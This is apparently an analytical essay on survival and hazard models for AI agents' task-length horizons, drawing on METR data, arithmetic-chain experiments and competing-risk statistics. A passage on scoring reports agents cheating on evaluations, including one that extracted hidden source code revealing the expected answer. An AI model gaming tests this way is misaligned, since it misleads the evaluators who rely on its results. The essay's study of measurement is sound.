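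Whole-task results can refute the assumption in special cases. The simplest is when agents complete a longer version of a task more often than a shorter one. Zhao also gives a subtler case, in which an agent always passes half of the 24-step tasks and never passes the other half, but has a 50% chance of passing each 48-step task. Under the prefix assumption, no task gets easier as it gets longer, so the average success rate could stay at 50% only if the spread of success rates also stayed the same. But the spread changes, since two runs of the same task both succeed 50% of the time on the short tasks and only 25% of the time on the long ones.

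The violation we would most expect is that long tasks are harder from the start. It usually goes unnoticed because its only effect is to make success fall faster with length. According to the anonymous paper on METR's data, this pattern might show up as a poor fit to a particular formula. That is true, but a poor fit reveals the violation only if the formula is the right one, since some other model that obeys the assumption would fit perfectly.

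### One number, two sources

The simplest way for the assumption to fail is for difficulty to grow as a power of length. Let the hazard that a run has accumulated by minute s of a task of length c be

Z · s^k · c^g

where Z is the task's frailty, k is the within-task shape, and g is a difficulty gradient. If g is 0, a task's length has no effect on its early minutes, and the prefix assumption holds. If g is 1, doubling a task's length doubles the risk in each of its minutes, including the first.

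A whole-task result reflects only the hazard accumulated by the end of the task, where s equals c. That hazard is Z · c^(k+g), so the success curve and the results of repeated runs depend only on the sum k + g. The anonymous paper derived this for METR's data, and Zhao extended it to a task observed at several lengths. The previous estimates of k are therefore estimates of k + g.

The median estimate for leading agents in METR's newer release was 1.9. The table shows four ways of reaching that value. The last column applies to an eight-hour task that the agent completes in half its runs.

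| Within-task shape k | Gradient g | Hazard when elapsed time doubles within a task | Hazard at the same minute of a task twice as long | Runs still on course after four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | −0.5 | 2.6 times as high | 29% lower | 88% |
| 1.9 | 0 | 87% higher | Unchanged | 83% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | Unchanged | 87% higher | 71% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 24% lower | 2.5 times as high | 63% |

All four rows give the same pass rates and the same agreement between runs. The bottom row uses the falling hazard that Ord and Hamilton proposed, at the steepest rate their fits suggest. So the repeated runs are evidence against a falling hazard only if long tasks don't start much harder than short ones.

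The formula also assumes that a task's length raises the risk of failure by the same factor at every point in the task. Zhao shows that if it doesn't, the way risk changes during a task depends on the task's length. For example, the risk could rise during long tasks but stay flat during short ones.

### Chains of small calculations

To test whether the assumption can fail in practice, Zhao built a task with a checkable answer at every step. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. For instance, if the model starts with 3, multiplies by 2 and adds 1, it carries 7 into the next step. Every value stays between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic never gets harder. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, with the same numbers.

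Zhao ran four experiments, each on 100 new chains, with eight runs of every chain at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. He shuffled the requests within each experiment so that a technical fault would not affect only one length. He recorded the design and main analysis of each experiment in dated documents before seeing its results, but did not deposit them with an outside registry.

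For each chain, he compared how often the model got the same steps right when they were the whole task and when they were the first half of a longer one. If length made no difference, the success rate on those steps would be equally likely to be higher or lower in the longer task. This allows an exact test that doesn't need a formula for the hazard.

| Experiment | Model and sampling | Shared steps | Loss of accuracy on them in the longer task, in percentage points (95% interval) |
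|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, more random than recommended | 24 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, more random than recommended | 24 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended | 24 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B, recommended | 24 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b, recommended | 48 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. It did worse on the longer version of 65 chains, equally well on 18 and better on 17. gpt-oss-20b had tasks of 48 and 96 steps because, in a trial on other chains, it made no mistakes in the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. This model did worse on the longer version of 85 chains and better on six.

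The prefix assumption therefore fails by a wide margin on this task. With recommended sampling, the longer task did not lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy over the first six steps, and most of the drop came just before step 24. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the drop was less concentrated at the end of the steps the two tasks shared. Its failure rate on steps 25 to 30 was 1.6% in the shorter task and 7.2% in the longer one.

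### What made the shared steps harder

A longer chain has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more values. To separate these two effects, Zhao added versions that asked for only the first half of the values. Those versions needed an extra sentence telling the model to stop there, so he also measured the effect of that sentence. The table gives the accuracy lost at each change, in percentage points.

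| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 (7.9 to 15.1) | 16.9 (12.8 to 21.0) |
| Asking for twice as many values, without the sentence | 1.3 (−3.5 to 5.8) | 11.4 (6.4 to 16.5) |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists account for the whole loss on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less than the input lengths at which researchers usually look for problems. The right entry may be harder to find in a longer list, but the cause could instead be that the model wrote 1.4 times as much when the lists were longer.

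Zhao tried to separate the two causes by looking for first errors that the model could have made by reading a neighboring list entry. Of the first errors on steps 19 to 24, 11 of 14 fit that description in the short task and 74 of 100 in the long one. These shares are too similar to favor either cause. Many errors also fit by chance, because every value is a single digit. In a larger set of 1,066 errors, 727 fit a slip of one or two places, but 402 fit a slip of five or six.

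The effect of asking for more values is less certain. The replication found a loss of 3.7 points on Qwen3-8B, within the margin of error of the later 1.3. For gpt-oss-20b, part of the 11.4 points comes from runs without a readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. Of the 800 runs at 96 steps, 69 had no readable answer, compared with at most 17 in any other version. If all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the loss from asking for more values would shrink to 2.7 points, but the total loss would still be at least 22.8.

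The effect can occur without errors carrying along the chain. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B separate sums, each with the previous value already written in, so a mistake in one could not affect the next and the model had no list to search. Accuracy on the first 24 sums fell by 3.6 percentage points, from 99.9%, when there were 48 in total. This drop was smaller in percentage points than the drop on the chains, but larger in odds. Zhao calls the comparison inconclusive.

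He then analyzed the chain results as if they were METR's, using only a pass or fail for each complete task. In the pilot, the repeated-run method gave a k of 7.4. The same method applied to checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave 3.8. In the replication the two figures were 5.2 and 3.6 with the more random sampling, and 6.3 and 4.9 with the recommended sampling, where the gap could be due to chance. Whole-task results thus exaggerated how steeply the risk rose within a run, as one would expect if they include a positive difficulty gradient. (The risk did rise on this task, as Zhao's comparison of the first and second halves of runs also shows.)

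These experiments show that the assumption can fail, but they don't show that it fails in METR's suite. Both models are small, and neither had tools, feedback or a chance to test its work, which agents normally have. Doubling the number of steps in a list of sums also isn't the same as doubling the time a human needs for a software problem. Even on the chains, results varied between experiments. Qwen3-8B's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 of the short task was 1.8% in one experiment and 5.4% in another with the same settings.

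### Tasks that models solve alone but not together

Larger models show a similar weakness on ordinary test questions. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question was about seven percentage points lower than when it answered them one at a time. Lucky answers during the selection can't explain this drop, because the researchers measured accuracy on single questions in fresh runs.

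Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the models reasoning less about each question. In the open models, the reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions, with a typical exponent of −0.54. At that rate, a question that shares a prompt with nine others gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models were not told to reason less, and most responses used less than a quarter of the space available. The shorter reasoning does little harm on questions that need little thought, and two sets of such questions showed no loss at all. The losses are largest on the questions with the longest reasoning.

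Which questions show losses depends heavily on the model. Losses on individual questions had a correlation of 0.81 between prompts of different sizes for the same model, but only 0.24 between different models. If the same is true of agents, the gradient g would differ from agent to agent, as frailty does, and an average over agents would not reveal it.

The size of the effect also varies between models. When Li and colleagues put six questions in each prompt, using all of GPQA-Diamond, Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9 points of accuracy, while seven open models lost between 4 and 26. Training seems to matter too. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, one open model lost less accuracy for a given cut in reasoning, though the training did not make the cut smaller.

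Reduced reasoning doesn't obviously explain why Zhao's chains became harder as they got longer. Qwen3-8B wrote more per step when the chain was longer, 195 tokens instead of 144. It wrote less only on the separate sums, 48 tokens instead of 54. Either the chains became harder for another reason, or the extra text was not useful reasoning.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested how well sixteen models process up to 2,000 simple items at once, for example when counting the positive reviews in a list. Every model could handle each item alone. Success declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items, then collapsed to below 20% for every model at 2,000. The number of items affected success more than the length of the text did.

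Most of this apparently strong evidence that items get harder when processed alongside others has the same limitation as METR's data, because a run succeeded only if the final total was exactly right. If any error spoiled the total, a constant error rate of one in 1,000 per item would give about 82% success at 200 items and 14% at 2,000. The success rate could therefore fall sharply even if each item stayed equally easy. Li and colleagues scored each question separately, so their results are more informative here.

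Li and colleagues suggest that an agent may likewise think too little about a hard step when it can see its earlier work. They tested only independent questions of the same kind, so this is still a conjecture for agents.

### Whether METR's long tasks start harder

There are reasons to expect the start of a long METR task to differ from a short task. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience at METR, says that longer tasks in the suite should not split trivially into shorter ones, so ten short math problems don't count as one long problem. A five-minute script needs little planning, but getting the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment requires deciding early how to use time and computing power. Long tasks may also demand more judgment or specialized knowledge, although the author doubts that missing knowledge explains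 agents' failures on METR's tasks. An agent can therefore fail in the first ten minutes of a long task by choosing a poor plan, when a ten-minute task would not have required that kind of planning.

Longer tasks can also be easier per hour than short ones. METR's January note mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The note's author considers price a decent proxy for engineers' hours. If it is, a survival reading would imply that agents face all their risk of failure at the very start of a job. More plausibly, the expensive jobs were easier per hour.

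Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model estimates how difficulty changes with length in METR's task suite. The model treats a task's difficulty as the sum of a smooth curve in the logarithm of human time, an effect shared by its family of similar tasks, and an effect specific to the task. The curve is the same for all 26 AI systems and can bend but never fall. It levels off between two and 30 minutes and is otherwise close to the straight line that METR's formula assumes. Allowing the curve to bend improved predictions on tasks left out of the fit, mostly for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

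A hazard per human minute depends directly on the slope of this curve. If we leave aside the scatter of tasks around it and measure difficulty in log-odds of failure, the pooled hazard at length t is

h(t) = d · (1 − p) / t

where p is the success rate and d is the rise in difficulty per unit of log time. Where the curve is straight, d is constant, and the formula is the log-logistic hazard that METR's fit implies. Going from four hours to eight then adds exactly as much difficulty as going from one hour to two, spread over four times as many minutes. That pushes the hazard per minute down on long tasks, whatever happens during a run.

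On the plateau, d is close to zero. Suppose an agent passes 75% of both two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the first two minutes of a 30-minute task were as hard as a typical two-minute task, the remaining 28 minutes would have to be almost free of risk. It seems more likely that 30-minute tasks are easier per minute from the start, or that the recorded times for short tasks include a lot of reading and setup. The gradient g would then be negative in this range, and a within-task shape estimated from these tasks would be too low.

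Nguyen and Fithian's results raise a further doubt about using minutes as the axis. After a simple rescaling, the abilities in their model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from their own curve do. METR's formula may in effect measure ability on a general scale of difficulty and express the result in hours. There is also no reason to expect the straight part of the curve to continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

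The plateau doesn't explain why Zhao's estimates exceed 1. When he dropped all tasks shorter than eight minutes, the intervals for nine of the ten leading agents in the newer release still excluded a constant hazard. But Nguyen and Fithian's curve is also based on whole-task results, so it can't show whether a four-hour task is harder than a two-hour task because of its last two hours or because it is harder throughout.

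Either explanation could therefore account for a k above 1. If errors compound as an agent works, its risk of failure per minute is higher four hours into an eight-hour task than at the start. If instead the difficulty of METR's tasks grows faster than the time people need for them, the agent's risk may be high from the first minute and may even fall as it works.

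## How do time limits, giving up and wrong submissions affect the measured hazard?

On the human-time axis, every run of a four-hour task counts as four hours long, whether the agent stopped after ten steps or a thousand. To see how risk changes as an agent works, we have to measure each run by the agent's steps, tokens or running time. Measured this way, runs end at different points and in different ways. An agent may submit a correct answer, submit a wrong one, give up, or use up its budget. The server may fail, or reviewers may disqualify the run because the agent cheated.

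Mixing easy and hard tasks can push the measured failure hazard up instead of down when time is measured by how long the agent has been running. Patients in a survival study leave mainly by dying, but an agent's run can also end in success, and agents usually succeed sooner on easy tasks. The runs still going after several hours may therefore be mostly on tasks that are hard for the agent, whereas in the survival reading of METR's curve the survivors are mostly on easy tasks.

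### A hazard for each ending

Statisticians call these endings competing risks, because each one prevents us from observing the others. Each ending j has its own hazard λⱼ(s), the rate at which runs still going at time s end in that way. The sum of these hazards is the total hazard of ending, which determines S(s), the share of runs still going at time s.

The cumulative incidence of an ending is the share of all runs that have ended in that way by time s:

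Fⱼ(s) = ∫₀ˢ S(u) λⱼ(u) du

It depends on the hazards of all the endings, because a run that succeeded in the first hour can't fail in the third.

A run is censored if observation stops before the run ends on its own. If a server crashes after two hours, we know only that the run had lasted that long. We can still use those two hours to estimate the hazards, provided the interrupted runs would have succeeded and failed at the same rates as the others still going at that point. A random server fault may meet this condition, but a crash caused by the agent's program running out of memory probably doesn't.

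Running out of budget counts as a failure if we want to know what an agent achieves within the budget, but as censoring if we want to know what risk the agent would face with more time.

### When easy tasks finish first

Suppose an agent attempts 500 easy and 500 hard tasks once each, with a limit of four hours of running time per task. On easy tasks, it submits correct answers at a rate of 0.9 per hour, submits wrong answers at 0.08 and gives up at 0.02. On hard tasks, the rates are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05. These rates stay constant during each task.

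| Hour | Correct | Wrong | Gave up | Failures as a share of endings | Failure hazard at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 328 | 90 | 28 | 26% | 0.17 |
| Second | 137 | 57 | 18 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Third | 62 | 39 | 13 | 45% | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 32 | 28 | 9 | 54% | 0.19 |

Failures double as a share of endings, and the failure hazard rises from 0.15 per hour at the start to 0.19, only because the mix of tasks changes. Hard tasks make up half of the runs at the start and 94% of those still going after four hours. An analyst who overlooked this change could wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less reliable in long runs.

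The share rises much more than the hazard because correct answers become rare among the remaining runs. The share would rise even if the agent failed at the same rate on every task, so it is a poor guide to whether risk increases during a run.

The formula for mixtures of constant hazards extends to this case. The pooled failure hazard now changes at a rate of

−Cov(λ_failure, λ_total among the runs still going)

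where λ_total is a task's hazard of ending in any way. If failure is the only ending, the covariance is a variance and the pooled hazard can only fall. With several endings it can move in either direction. It rises in the example because the tasks with the higher failure rate end more slowly overall. If the agent instead submitted wrong answers to hard tasks within minutes, those runs would leave first and the failure hazard would fall.

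After four hours, 56% of runs have ended with a correct answer, 21% with a wrong answer and 7% with the agent giving up, while 16% are unfinished. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a success rate of 56%, and dropping them gives 66%. With a two-hour limit, these rates would be 46% and 71%. With no limit, the agent would complete 62% of the tasks correctly. Dropping unfinished runs therefore overstates the agent's success rate, and more so when the limit is tighter.

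### What the times and types of ending cannot reveal

If we use these results to predict how often the agent would fail on longer work that it can't finish within four hours, treating correct answers as censored makes the prediction too high. If the agent kept its failure rates of 0.1 per hour on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, 44% of runs would fail within four hours. Adding up the failure hazard of the remaining runs predicts 51%, because the runs that finished early were mostly on easy tasks, where the agent was less likely to fail.

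We couldn't detect this mistake from when and how the attempts ended. An agent attempting 1,000 equally hard tasks would produce the same table if its failure rate rose from 0.15 to 0.19 per hour and its rate of correct answers fell from 0.50 to 0.15 per hour. For that agent, 51% would be the right prediction.

In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that however strongly the different endings depend on one another, a model with independent endings can produce exactly the same distribution of times and types. That model gives each type of ending the hazard we observe and lets the endings operate independently. So even with unlimited data on when and how runs end, we can't tell whether the runs in which an agent gave up were about to fail anyway, or whether runs that hit the limit were close to succeeding.

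James Heckman and Bo Honoré showed in 1989 that observed variables can help us learn how the endings depend on one another if those variables change the endings' rates by different factors. For agents, one such variable might be an instruction never to give up. If a variable makes one ending almost impossible in some runs, we can observe the other endings there with little interference and compare those runs with runs where the variable has other values. The variable has to affect the hazards in a fixed way, vary widely and be unrelated to unobserved difficulty. An experimenter could make instructions unrelated to difficulty by assigning them at random, but mild instructions might not change the rates enough.

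Repeated runs solve part of the problem. In the example, two runs of the same task would end the same way more often than runs of two different tasks, which would rule out the alternative in which all tasks are equally hard. But a bad early plan could make an agent more likely both to give up and to submit a wrong answer in that run alone, and repeating the task wouldn't reveal this dependence.

### Are failed runs longer than successful ones?

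Studies of coding agents usually find that failed runs are longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, and their lengths varied more. The researchers had expected this because agents can get stuck and follow unproductive paths.

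Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 of the benchmark's tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so harder tasks could explain the difference.

They then compared different agents on the same task, and the result reversed. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks. Task difficulty therefore explains at least part of the original pattern, as it does in the worked example.

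The second comparison is also confounded, because the agents that solve a task tend to be the stronger ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the habits of six agents in detail and found that the strong ones spent 35–37% of their steps checking their work, compared with 12–19% for the weak ones. Successful runs may therefore be longer because stronger agents check more, not because working longer helps. Separating these effects would require comparing successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task, but the dataset has only one run for each agent on each task.

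Differences in step limits make run lengths harder to compare. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that the agent RepairAgent stops after 40 rounds of thinking and acting, while OpenHands can take up to 100. If both got stuck and ran to their limits, OpenHands's failed run would be two and a half times as long. Mehtiyev and Assunção's dataset is also missing some runs from three agents because of timeouts or technical faults. If the timeouts were mostly long failures, leaving them out makes failed runs look shorter than they were.

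The time a run ends is also a poor measure of when the agent lost the task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs, mostly by estimating how often the agent would still succeed if it continued from successive points. The step that lost the task came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and it was never the last step. Eighteen of the runs continued to the step limit, so a hazard based on when runs end would place those failures at the limit, even though the agent had lost the task earlier.

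A change in how agents fail can therefore look like a change in when they go wrong. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, by type of failure. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 runs and o1 in two. GPT-4 abandoned the task early in eight runs and o1 in 16, including runs where the model submitted an answer without checking it. Repetition can continue until the budget runs out, while abandonment ends a run early, so the failure hazard on the agent's clock could shift towards the start of runs even if both models made their first mistakes at similar points. Kwa and colleagues caution that o1's failures came from harder tasks.

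### How METR scores timeouts, faults and cheating

METR says it checks after the runs finish whether the token limit was high enough for the agent. It often has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks. Restarting is reasonable if faults are unrelated to the outcome, but a ten-hour run is more likely to hit a fault than a one-hour run. The runs that finish without a fault will therefore be somewhat shorter than usual, and more often successful if successes tend to come early.

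In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, each run had a budget of 32 million tokens, the largest METR had used. METR also calculated what the agent's horizon would have been with smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. Increasing the budget beyond five million tokens raised the horizon only modestly. For some models, scores rose again just before the limit because the agent received a reminder to submit its work.

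A tight step limit can make the hazard appear to rise with task length, measured in human time. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake and typically needs 30 steps per human hour, with log-normal variation between runs and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. With a limit of 240 steps, it completes 92% of four-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through the first two points has a shape of 3. Comparing the single-run and double-success curves at eight hours would give a k of about 2, close to what Zhao finds for most leading agents in METR's newer data.

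The token limit is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's high k, since a larger token budget helped it so little. A limit could matter more for agents attempting longer tasks.

Decisions about cheating and broken tasks had a larger effect on the same agent's horizon. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Removing seven tasks that METR considered problematic raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Removing those tasks but counting the cheating runs as successes would have given about 5 hours 15 minutes.

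Re-scoring fewer than 4% of the runs could have such a large effect because few tasks lie near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Solving one or two more of them can noticeably raise an agent's horizon.

The rule matters even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gives a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Dropping them widens the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours.

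Cheating cuts off an honest attempt whose outcome we can't observe. If we want to know what the agent could have done honestly, counting cheating as failure assumes that the honest attempt would have failed, and counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded. Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded about as often as it did in its other runs. That overestimates the agent's ability if agents cheat mainly when they are struggling. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about this agent.

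Some newer tasks need human judgment to score even when the agent doesn't cheat. Newsroom America reports that in its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and that METR researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. On such tasks, whether a submission counts as correct depends on the judges' standards as well as the agent's work.

### Which findings survive a change of rules

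Some findings about hazards hold up when an evaluator changes the budget or the scoring, but success rates and horizons usually don't.

| Change | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| A longer budget | The hazard and cumulative incidence of each ending before the old limit | Overall success rate and time horizon |
| Counting some successes as failures | The total hazard of ending | The separate hazards of success and failure, the horizon, κ and k |
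| Dropping some runs | Nothing, unless the evaluator drops them at random | Every hazard and success rate |

In the worked example, 46% of runs end correctly within two hours whether the limit is two hours or four, provided the agent doesn't react to the limit. METR's reminder breaks that condition near the end of the budget, and an agent that knows its budget from the start may plan around it. To compare hazards under two budgets, an evaluator should look at times well before the smaller limit and give the agent the same information about its budget in both cases.

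Estimates of k depend on which runs pass, so they need a separate check for each scoring rule. Zhao normally leaves out runs that METR flagged for fatal errors. When he included them, the number of leading agents with a k significantly above 1 stayed at nine of ten in the newer release and fell from five of five to four of five in the older one.

His finding that gpt-oss-20b does worse on the same steps in a longer chain holds under several rules for handling runs without a readable answer. On the longer chain, 21 of these runs had used up the token budget. Accuracy still falls substantially whether the unreadable runs are counted as failures or as correct, and it falls by 27 percentage points when they are dropped from every version.

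## Does the error rate rise or fall inside a single run?

When a run ends is a poor guide to when the agent went wrong, so a direct test has to check the agent's work step by step. Researchers have done this mostly on artificial tasks in which every step has a known answer. Many of their results suggest that the error rate rises, but "error rate" can mean two things, and only one is a failure hazard.

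### First errors and later errors

The first-error hazard at a step is the chance that the agent gets that step wrong, given that it got every earlier step right. Step accuracy is the share of all runs in which the agent gets the step right, including runs in which it has already made a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, then gets 30% of the remaining steps wrong.

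| Step | Runs with no earlier error | First-error hazard | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| 50 | 37% | 2% | 80% |
| 100 | 14% | 2% | 74% |

Step accuracy falls by 24 points although the first-error hazard never changes. The whole decline comes from the consequences of earlier mistakes.

If a task requires every step to be right, those consequences can't affect the outcome. The chance of completing N steps is

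(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λ_N)

where λₛ is the first-error hazard at step s. Errors that cause further errors do their damage only in runs that have already failed. They matter when an agent can repair its mistakes, because they make it harder to get back on course.

Mixing easy and hard tasks distorts pooled first-error curves just as it distorts success curves. Mixing can only lower the later values, so a fall in the pooled first-error hazard could come from mixing or from a real decline within runs, but a rise must have another cause.

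Step accuracy avoids this problem if every run continues to the same length and the researchers score every step. If runs end at different times, the late steps come only from the runs still going, which may be on harder tasks. Predictions of failure have a similar weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that such predictions succeed mostly by distinguishing one task from another. Between runs of the same task, predictions made early in the run were little better than chance.

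### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again.

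The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the models were still less accurate than on the first turn. Adding errors lowered their accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

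The error-free condition is the relevant one for the first-error hazard, because a run that reaches turn 100 without a mistake has an error-free history. It also avoids the mixing problem, because the researchers gave every run that history instead of waiting to see which runs reached turn 100 without a mistake. The smaller models therefore had a higher first-error hazard at turn 100 than at the start. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which are much larger, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so their hazard rose little if at all. They still became less accurate when their history contained errors.

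The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason before each answer, avoided self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the history, or that the models may be protected because the system deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

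Agents that use tools show a similar pattern. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined whether each tool call stayed on a task's standard path. After a call that left the path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, from a baseline of 18.1%. The comparison is within each run, so differences between tasks can't explain the increase, but a difficult stretch of a task could cause two neighboring calls to leave the path without one causing the other. The paper concludes that agents drift off course gradually rather than through one wrong call.

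Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These judgments cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents made similar mistakes and still succeeded.

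### A constant hazard and falling accuracy in the same study

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports both a constant and a rising hazard from the same 10,664 runs. Success fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as it would under a constant hazard. But in the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which the paper describes as a rising hazard.

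The two results are compatible because the second measures step accuracy, not the hazard of a first error. The paper also reports that agents rarely recovered after a mistake, and in that case step accuracy must fall even if the hazard is constant. For example, suppose 38% of runs are wrong from the start and each of the rest has a constant hazard that gives it a 34% chance of going wrong by the end. If no run recovers, accuracy averages 58% in the first third and 44% in the last.

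The 28 geometric results out of 36 are weaker evidence of a constant hazard than they seem, because the paper compared a geometric curve with only two alternatives, a straight line and a sudden threshold. A gently rising hazard could still have counted as geometric. In most of the other eight cases, strong models were almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly, which implies a steeply rising hazard.

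Several models' success rates also fell faster than a constant hazard would predict on the one task that required tool use, in which the agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links and 13% with 16, where a constant hazard would give 76% with 16. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant hazard would give 45%. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on only 15 runs. Qwen2.5-7B even did better with 16 links (33%) than with four (7%).

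### Comparing the two halves of a run

Zhao derived a check that needs neither a formula for the hazard nor the prefix assumption. If an agent's hazard on a task is constant, its chance of reaching step 2t without an error is the square of its chance of reaching step t. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of getting the first 24 steps right has a 64% chance of getting all 48 right. The chance of reaching step 2t is higher than the square if the agent accumulates less hazard in the second half of those steps than in the first, and lower if it accumulates more.

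Because tasks differ, the chance of reaching step t has to be squared separately for each task, as in the double-success rate. The check therefore compares how often one run reaches step 2t with how often two runs both reach step t. All the runs are of the same tasks at the same length, and the only assumption is that the runs are independent.

Zhao applied it to the chains of small calculations he used to test the prefix assumption. In the table, a negative gap means more hazard accumulated in the second half.

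| Experiment | Checkpoints | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | 24 and 48 | −49.5 (−55.2 to −43.8) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, more random sampling | 24 and 48 | −52.5 (−58.5 to −46.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, recommended sampling | 24 and 48 | −63.2 (−69.3 to −56.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, decomposition | 24 and 48 | −60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, separate sums | 24 and 48 | −34.6 (−41.0 to −28.0) |
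| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | −13.2 (−17.5 to −9.1) |

As Zhao notes, a negative gap shows only that hazard accumulated faster in the second half on some chains, not that it did so on all of them or that the hazard rose at every step. But because no chain can contribute a gap below −100 points, an average of −63 means that hazard accumulated faster in the second half on at least 63% of chains. For gpt-oss-20b, the minimum is only 13%.

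The later calculations were no harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate was 1.4% to 4.6% in each block of six steps, about as low as on the first half of the chain. The extra risk came from working on those steps late in a long task. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's reasoning about the first half, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

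### Outputs that must be right throughout

Other studies score only complete outputs and compare the scores across different lengths. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools. The models shifted letters along an alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Most results are based on about 100 problems at each length.

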